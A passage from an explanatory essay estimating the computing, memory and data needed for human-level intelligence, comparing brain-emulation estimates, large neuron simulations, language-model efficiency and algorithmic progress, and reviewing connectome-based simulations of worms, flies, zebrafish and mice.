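| Moravec | Match the brain's useful work, judging by the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Perform tasks as well as a person | 10<sup>15</sup> |
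| Sandberg and Bostrom | Track the average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Track every spike | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Track voltages along each neuron's branches | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Track where groups of proteins are inside each cell | 10<sup>30</sup> |

The last figure is a billion times the level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. The two are compatible because simulating a machine in detail can take far more computing than the machine itself does. Tracking every atom in a pocket calculator would be hard even with a supercomputer, but a cheap chip can do the same sums as the calculator. If the brain's molecules matter only through a few overall effects, engineers can leave out most of the molecular detail. If they matter individually, the high figures apply to an emulation, but not necessarily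 to an intelligent machine of another design.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer that began full operation in 2025, does about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That is enough for every row down to individual spikes. Tracking voltages along the branches would take more than 5,000 such machines, and simulating the level in the last row is not feasible.

### Memory and the links between chips

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now how much data the chips can hold and how fast they can exchange it, rather than how fast they can compute.

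By a rough calculation, matching a human brain takes far more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that many AI companies use, does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 is fast enough, but it holds only 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte per synapse takes 150 terabytes, which would fill about 1,900 H100s and leave nearly all of their arithmetic capacity unused.

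Reading the data is slow too. An H100 can read all of its memory about 40 times a second. A simulator that reads every synapse 1,000 times per simulated second would run about 24 times slower than a real brain, even though the chips could do the arithmetic in time. A program that reads a synapse only when a spike arrives reads much less data, but that data is scattered across memory, which chips read inefficiently.

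The machine must also deliver spikes between neurons. If each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second and reaches about 1,700 synapses, that makes 150 trillion signals a second. If the programmer spreads the neurons over the 1,900 chips at random and each signal takes four bytes, every chip would receive about 320 gigabytes a second, while a typical network link between servers carries about 50. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip reduces the traffic, because most connections in the brain are short. Brains avoid this problem by storing each connection's strength in the connection itself.

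More detailed brain models need more memory and computation. The simplest store one number per synapse, while models that simulate the ion channels in a neuron's membrane must track several changing quantities for every segment of every branch. A bigger computer would not by itself produce a good copy of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms.

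### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Researchers have already run networks of this size. In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a model with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. The simulation took 50 days on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors, so it ran about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

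The connections would have filled about 10,000 terabytes, more than Izhikevich could store, so the program regenerated them from a formula at every simulated millisecond. Each simulated millisecond took 72 minutes to compute. Regenerating the connections saved memory but slowed the simulation, and it meant that synapses could not retain changes from learning. Izhikevich claimed little for the result, since one second of a model adds little to neuroscience. The purpose was to find out what a simulation of that size requires.

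In 2024 Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues published a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of activity took one to two minutes, depending on how often the neurons fired. Much of the engineering went into a two-level system for routing spikes between GPUs. The researchers used brain scans to set the connections between regions, and the model reproduced some of the slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners record in a resting person.

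| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Time for one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 | 50 days |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 | 1–2 minutes |

The later run was tens of thousands of times faster, but it used about 500 times as many processors and had about a twentieth as many synapses. In late 2025, Markus Diesmann's group at the Jülich research centre in Germany reported tests suggesting that the supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion spiking neurons with 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has.

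Existing computers can hold a human-sized network of very simple neurons and run it no more than about a hundred times slower than real time. None of these networks thinks or talks, because they have as many parts as a brain but don't copy it faithfully.

### AI systems that copy no brain

A system that does intellectual work without imitating a brain gives more direct evidence of how much hardware human-level intelligence needs in practice. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on silicon chips in data centres, and models of this kind can now prove major mathematical theorems. Claude's artificial neurons are loosely based on real ones, but nobody copied a brain's wiring to make it.

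Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but outsiders try to estimate it from prices and chip speeds. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the Opus 4 versions of Claude use about 450 billion parameters at a time. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and are roughly like synapse strengths. For each token, or short piece of text, it produces, a model does about two operations per active parameter. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, that comes to 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, about a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

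Nesov also assumed that only an eighth of the model is active at any moment. It would then have 3.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at one byte each, compared with 150 terabytes for the synapses.

These figures depend on a guess about models that are no longer Anthropic's strongest. Hard problems also take long runs, often with many copies working together, and a thousand copies at this speed would use 4.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. A person also sees and moves, which a language model writing text doesn't have to do. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that skilled intellectual work needs vastly more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. It also gives some support to the view that Carlsmith's figure is generous.

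### How quickly software lowers the requirement

McCarthy expected better programs to do more with the same hardware, and a good deal of evidence from recent AI supports him. To measure this, researchers must compare models from different years, but tests soon become too easy for new models, and the harder tests that replace them are too hard for old ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. They had 1,324 scores and fitted them to this formula:

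score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub>, the slope, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, with 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. For example, the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test about what pronouns refer to, is set at 0 and its slope at 1. OpenAI's GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 83 per cent on it, and GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, 93 per cent. Because most models share some tests with others, the formula can compare two models that never took the same test.

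The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To separate the contributions of software and hardware, the researchers combined this trend with data on how much computation went into training each model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, reports in its summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that developers each year need about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same capability. After three years at that rate, reaching a capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

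Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of the years 2012 to 2023 found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell threefold each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a yearly reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold for models that catch up with a level others have already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this result depends on two or three models. Their developers had apparently used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. This is a good objection to the highest figures, but even the lowest estimate, a threefold reduction each year, comes to about 59,000-fold after ten years.

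The price of running AI has fallen even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a graduate-level science test. In January 2025 a model could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

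However, prices can fall without any drop in the hardware needed, when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profits or, as one of Roodman and Bye's readers pointed out, when investors cover a company's losses. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. Another reader expected a much slower fall in the cost of finished work, which includes failed attempts, automatic checks and a person to approve the result.

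Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion as Ho and colleagues' estimate. Kaplan (2026) shared internal data about the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outsiders had generally expected more. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the Opus 4 models and revised the estimate after the announcement.

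Language models can become more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text in the first stage of training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of the gain presumably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. That stage also uses computing, so the example doesn't show that better software produced the whole gain.

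### The bitter lesson and gains that need scale

The history of AI also supports the opposite view. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern that had repeated over 70 years. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then a general method that could use more computing overtook that program. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers had hoped their understanding would matter more.

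This history counts against McCarthy's view that heavy calculation was usually a sign that designers had not understood the problem. But Sutton's point is about methods as much as machines. The winning programs used search and learning, which improve with more computing, while many of the programs they replaced would have gained little from faster chips. Faster hardware helped the winning programs prevail only because their software could use it.

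This makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to software. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations on small models and could account for a gain of less than tenfold. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold. Much of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

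The largest improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and compared how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, which is fairly poor, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, gave about the same benefit at every size.

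The transformer is partly a software advance and partly a way of getting more out of large computers. Its design would have brought only a modest improvement to an earlier laboratory with a small computer. The value of such a program depends on the size of the hardware, whereas the threshold claim treats hardware and programs as separate contributions. Figures such as "six times less computation a year" may therefore not hold for someone whose hardware never grows.

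Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion from scale is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

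Davidson's numbers only illustrate the reasoning, and he asks AI companies to publish the real ones. The reasoning is sound for a single year. But the period that matters for McCarthy's claim about old computers is a decade in which training runs grow a million times larger, and over that time the small differences could multiply into a large one.

### Running, training and discovering

Human-level intelligence needs very different amounts of hardware depending on whether the hardware is used to run a finished system, train it, or discover how to build it.

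Running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, so a company with the hardware to train one can run a very large number of copies. Nesov guesses that one copy of Claude needs around 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. If Anthropic trained it with 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 100 days, the training machines averaged about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. By these figures, the same machines could afterwards run about 250,000 copies at once, though memory limits would reduce that number in practice.

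Growing up is the nearest equivalent a brain has to training. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it uses about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a hundred times larger, although it also covers far more text than anyone could read. Some people would count evolution as part of the brain's training. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating the evolution of the nervous system in a computer might take around 10<sup>41</sup> operations. But a child learns to speak with a brain that evolution has already produced. The gap between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> is a reason to count the computation for training a brain separately from the computation for discovering its design.

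Discovery takes computing because researchers have to test their ideas, and most of the ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

Here L is the amount of research labour, from people or AI systems, and C is the computing available for experiments. If a company multiplies its labour by ten but keeps the same computers, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast, compared with ten times if it multiplies both by ten. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half after accounting for the likely growth in experimental computing.

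The exponents are assumptions, but spending suggests that companies highly value experiments and the other uses of computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is about 90 times the 2023 rate. Part of this pays for answering customers' questions, so it isn't a measure of research, but it does show that small training runs don't imply a small need for hardware.

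Kaplan similarly gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress, but still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He expects computing to remain an important foundation for the work. These statements are consistent if hardware now contributes mainly by helping people and AI systems find better programs.

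In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the computing used for training. They assume that investment in computing also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow down software too. They also assume that software alone can't cause an explosion of progress, so their model can't be evidence against one.

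### Byrnes's argument for brain-like AI on little hardware

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that a future kind of AI that learns in a brain-like way could pass human level on so little hardware that a small group might build it in a basement. He thinks today's enormous data centres are a misleading guide to how much hardware intelligence needs.

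Byrnes argues from the human brain, which learns to speak, do science and run companies with perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and one lifetime of experience. At least one method of learning is therefore that efficient. He thinks the method is also fairly simple. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, although different areas do very different jobs, which suggests a general learning procedure. The human genome, which has to specify the whole body, holds less than a gigabyte of information. He argues that language models work differently and get much of their ability from the vast amount of text that people have written, so the computing they use is poor evidence of how much a brain-like method would need.

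Byrnes estimates that training would take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, based on a comparison with a person growing up that leaves out evolution. A hundred H100s working at full speed could do this in about four months. They would use around 70 kilowatts, which is more than most basements could supply but manageable for a small company. Running the trained model would cost even less. Even a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need only 200 kilowatts, or $20 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

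The argument is strongest for running a human-level system. The brain already does all these things in real time, and if its useful work amounts to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, no law of physics prevents a small computer from doing the same. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and memory is a problem for a single graphics card. At one byte per synapse, the synapses alone would fill nearly 2,000 H100s. Byrnes's conclusion therefore requires a program that uses much less storage than the brain seems to have. This is possible, since many synapses may store the same thing or nothing useful, but the brain's existence doesn't prove it.

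Critics also reply that a newborn's brain is not a blank learning machine. Evolution adjusted its starting connections, its drives and the timing of its development over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers would have to find substitutes for all of them. Byrnes regards finding them as part of the design work, which people can do by thinking and by studying brains, without needing a computer to search blindly. The small size of the genome supports his view that there is not much to find, but it doesn't show that finding it is easy, because even a short program can be extremely hard to discover.

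New machine learning methods have usually started out inefficient, and researchers have spent years improving them through many experiments on increasingly large computers. If brain-like AI follows the same course, its first versions will need far more hardware than later ones, and large companies will probably build them before individuals can at home. Byrnes expects a much shorter interval between the first promising results and a system that surpasses people. He thinks one central method accounts for most of intelligence, which no one can check until someone finds that method.

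Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements in AI looked modest on small models and showed their full advantage only on large ones. If the brain's method of learning is like that, a small group in a basement might try it on a small model, see little benefit and give it up.

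## How much detail a brain simulation needs, from worms to mice

Even with a big enough computer, modellers have to decide what to include in a simulation. A connectome shows which neurons connect and roughly how many synapses join each pair, but not how strong the synapses are, how each cell responds to its inputs, or which chemicals alter those responses. If the wiring fixes most of what a brain does, modellers can guess these other details or leave them out. Otherwise, they have to measure much more. Animals with small brains provide most of the evidence on this question, because researchers can compare individual simulated neurons with real ones.

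A simulation's lifelike behaviour is weak evidence by itself that it reproduces how a brain works. Modellers always add something to the measured wiring, and the addition may produce most of the behaviour. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what they copied, what they guessed or trained, and whether the model still works after they scramble the part they copied.

### A worm with 302 neurons

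The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing cells by hand on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. Forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does, although an ordinary computer could easily run a model of that size.

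The map is part of the trouble because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, White's team pieced it together from five worms, and 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The map also lacks the cells' electrical properties. To measure those, researchers have to cut the worm open, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time, so modellers have borrowed many values from other animals. The voltage in most of the worm's neurons probably rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes, so the integrate-and-fire model describes them poorly.

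Signals also travel outside the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons by switching on single neurons with light and watching the other neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 kinds, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

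Modellers have still made progress. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its signals ran only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and gives them 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the worm zigzags towards food.

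The team took the connections from the map but not the strengths of the synapses. An optimisation program adjusted the strengths until the simulated neurons rose and fell together in much the same way as neurons in recordings from live worms. The match is weak evidence, because the program was set up to produce it. Better evidence is that the simulated worm moved forward badly when the team deleted its synapses or gap junctions, so the wiring was contributing to at least this one behaviour.

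Another approach is to predict neural activity from recordings alone, without using the wiring. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the activity of the worms' neurons for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm shows that a complete wiring diagram can be far from enough to simulate a brain. The problem may be less severe in other animals, though, because the worm relies unusually heavily on smoothly varying voltages and drifting chemicals.

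### A fly brain built from point neurons

The fruit fly is a better case for anyone who hopes that wiring is enough. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female's brain, with some 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Neuron i has a voltage, v, and a running total of recent input, g, which change like this:

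dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / τ

The resting voltage, V<sub>rest</sub>, is −52 millivolts. T, which sets how slowly the voltage follows the input, is 20 milliseconds, and τ, which sets how fast the input fades, is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g rises or falls 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, depending on whether the sender excites or inhibits other cells. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

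Suppose neuron A has 100 synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. One spike from A adds 27.5 millivolts to B's running total, but the total fades before B's voltage can rise that far. The voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 B needs to fire. If A spikes again 10 milliseconds later, the combined rise is about 7.8 millivolts and B fires, but if the second spike comes 20 milliseconds after the first, the rise peaks at about 6.5 millivolts and B does not fire.

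Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier measurements and models. They predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from its neurotransmitter, which a program had inferred from microscope images.

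To test whether the wiring mattered, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights and ran the model again. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights. This is strong evidence that the measured connections carried the signal from taste to muscle, rather than some general property of large networks.

They also tested the model against live flies. They picked 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, activated each in the model, and then used light to activate the same type in real flies and see whether the proboscis lifted:

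| | Real flies lifted the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most neurons have nothing to do with lifting the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. More impressively, 10 of the 11 lifts the model predicted happened. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were right. Without the 106 from this experiment, the figure is 84 per cent, which is probably the fairer measure.

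Some of the correct predictions were new. Ir94e taste neurons respond to salt, among other things, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies. In the model they suppressed feeding except when the sugar signal was strong, and the same happened in real flies. In a separate circuit that controls antenna cleaning, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. Counting the synapses would not have been enough to predict it.

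The model failed to predict that a neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis. Phantom probably does this by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but the model's neurons never fire without input, so there was nothing for Phantom to inhibit. The model also wrongly predicted that a neuron called Usnea would be unimportant for feeding. When the team blocked an enzyme that cells need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea may depend on a chemical signal that the model leaves out.

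Raising or lowering the fitted constant by 30 per cent reduced the accuracy only to 85 to 88 per cent. The model was more sensitive to whether a transmitter excites or inhibits. It assumes that glutamate inhibits, as it usually does in flies. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excite instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the 106-neuron test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

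The model is therefore good at predicting which neurons matter in a short path from a sense organ to a muscle. Shiu and colleagues don't trust its exact firing rates, and it doesn't simulate hunger, memory or learning.

### Wiring plus a task

Detecting motion is a harder test because it depends on timing. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The visual system repeats the same small circuit, called a column, hundreds of times, so the model copies the wiring of a few columns across 721 columns. That left 734 unknown numbers: how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

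They set these numbers by showing the model clips from an animated film and training it to work out which way each part of the picture was moving, not by fitting them to recordings from flies. Then they compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Across 50 trained models, the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The models also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of movement.

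The researchers removed one ingredient at a time to find out what each contributed. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it was bad at predicting direction. With training but only a rough list of which cell types connect, it predicted the cells' activity poorly. Merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another was about as bad as skipping the training, but merging the four kinds of T4 cell did no harm.

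Shiu's model works even though it makes every neuron identical, probably because it was tested on a different task. To predict whether a fly will extend its proboscis, a model needs to get signals to the right motor neuron. To detect movement, it has to compare what one part of the eye sees now with what a neighbouring part saw a moment ago, so some cells must respond later than others.

Even with the right wiring and the right task, the models didn't always work the same way. Real T4c cells respond to upward movement, but only some of the 50 models reproduced this. In others, the cells preferred downward movement or had no preference. The upward models did the task best, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for the downward ones. The two groups also differed in which of two neighbouring cell types responded to light and which to dark. A single measurement of T4c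 in a real fly is enough to rule out the wrong group, so a few recordings can help a lot when the wiring is already known.

Lappalainen and colleagues think the approach works partly because each neuron connects to few others. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They hid the strengths of the connections and tried to recover the networks' activity from the wiring and the task. The correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when four-fifths did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case.

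### Eon's fly with a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reproduces the announcement, in which Eon put the underlying brain model's accuracy at 95 per cent. That figure matches the score in the 106-neuron test, but Shiu and colleagues reported 91 per cent for all their predictions.

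Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful, and explains how the fly works. The program repeats four steps for every 15 milliseconds of the fly's life:

1. It turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. It calculates how the brain model responds.
3. It reads a handful of output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "go forward".
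4. It moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain is only one of the parts, and most of the others came from elsewhere:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Measured wiring with Shiu's point neurons |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Links from senses to brain and from brain to body | Chosen by hand |
| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
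| Body | An X-ray scan of a fly, with 87 joints |
| Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger | Largely missing |

Activity in the brain model triggers the simulated fly's turns, but a separately trained controller moves its legs. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair but limited, because a real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying signals down from the brain, many of them working in groups, and Eon's program reads only a few. The company calls the visual activity "decorative" and warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

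Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on mapping fly brains, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He is unlikely to be hostile to the goal, since he has long argued for preserving human brains so that someone might upload them one day. He wrote that the field still lacks "the precise electrophysiological and molecular dynamics of each neuron and synapse type", and that filling this gap will probably take many years, possibly decades. He argued that in a real upload, all of the roughly 100,000 neurons would behave as they do in a living fly doing the same thing. He also accused Eon of using hype to raise money from naive investors.

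Hayworth and Eon agree on most of the facts. Eon writes in its post that nobody should take its simulated fly as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour. They disagree about the word "upload", and Hayworth is right about that. If an upload is an emulation of a fly, its internal activity has to match a fly's, and Eon hasn't shown that it does. An easy check, which Eon doesn't report in its post, would be to shuffle the brain's wiring, as Shiu did, and see whether the simulated fly still finds its food.

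### The male fly and its video games

Eon's brain map stopped at the neck, so it left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry that moves a fly's legs and wings. On 3 September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a connectome of a male fly that includes this cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. Modellers can now trace a path from the eye or antenna through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles.

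A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that the trained controllers in Eon's fly replaced circuits that control much of a real fly's movement. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that control a body part mostly get their strongest input from sensors in the same part, and the brain's higher regions only weakly influence these local loops. The researchers estimated influence by simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, so laboratory tests could still prove them wrong.

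The male fly connectome is free to download, and within days people had posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slashes at blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it. Most of the demonstrations lacked a working loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted its connection strengths until the fly did what they wanted, and Mineault wrote that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point".

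If a program can learn to turn any pattern of activity into button presses, then almost any large network will work, including a random one. We can credit the fly's wiring only if the same training works worse on a scrambled copy.

Mineault thinks getting a full loop to work in an unaltered connectome is still a research problem. The map gives the number of synapses between two cells but leaves out their exact strengths, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. He also points out that flies are a favourable case because their wiring is similar from one fly to the next and drives much of what they do, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning. Success with a standard fly diagram may therefore be a poor guide to how well a diagram of an experienced mouse's brain would work.

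### Predicting a fish's brain activity

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can watch most of its brain at work. ZAPBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. The fish's head was fixed in place, but the fish could try to swim. The recording covers nine situations, such as patterns moving around the fish, lights flashing or one side going dark. Models have to predict the neurons' future activity from their recent activity. Modellers train them on part of the recording and test them on the rest, which includes one situation that the models never see in training.

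One entry predicted the raw three-dimensional video without first picking out neurons. It did better than methods that follow individual neurons when given a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In the situation it had never seen, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help.

A good score on ZAPBench would not make a model an emulation, because the benchmark measures how accurate the predictions are, not how the model makes them. The recording also captures only about one image a second, and the fastest neurons change about a hundred times faster than that. ZAPBench has so far revealed little about structure because its first models had no wiring data to use. Januszewski and Jain now report a preliminary release of data that combine activity and wiring from a single zebrafish. Modellers will be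 able to test whether adding the connectome improves their predictions, which is one of the most direct tests of its value proposed so far.

A smaller study gives some reason for optimism. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a part of the fish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. They used the synapse counts to build a very simple model without spikes. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. So the wiring of one animal was enough to predict a good deal about others, at least in a circuit with a simple, rather mechanical job.

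### A cubic millimetre of mouse and a simulated piece of rat

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. It contains some 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. People had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the axons by January 2025. The project, called MICrONS, is especially useful because the researchers recorded the neurons' responses in the living mouse before mapping the same tissue. But many of the axons in the block come from elsewhere in the brain, and the map doesn't show what signals they were carrying.

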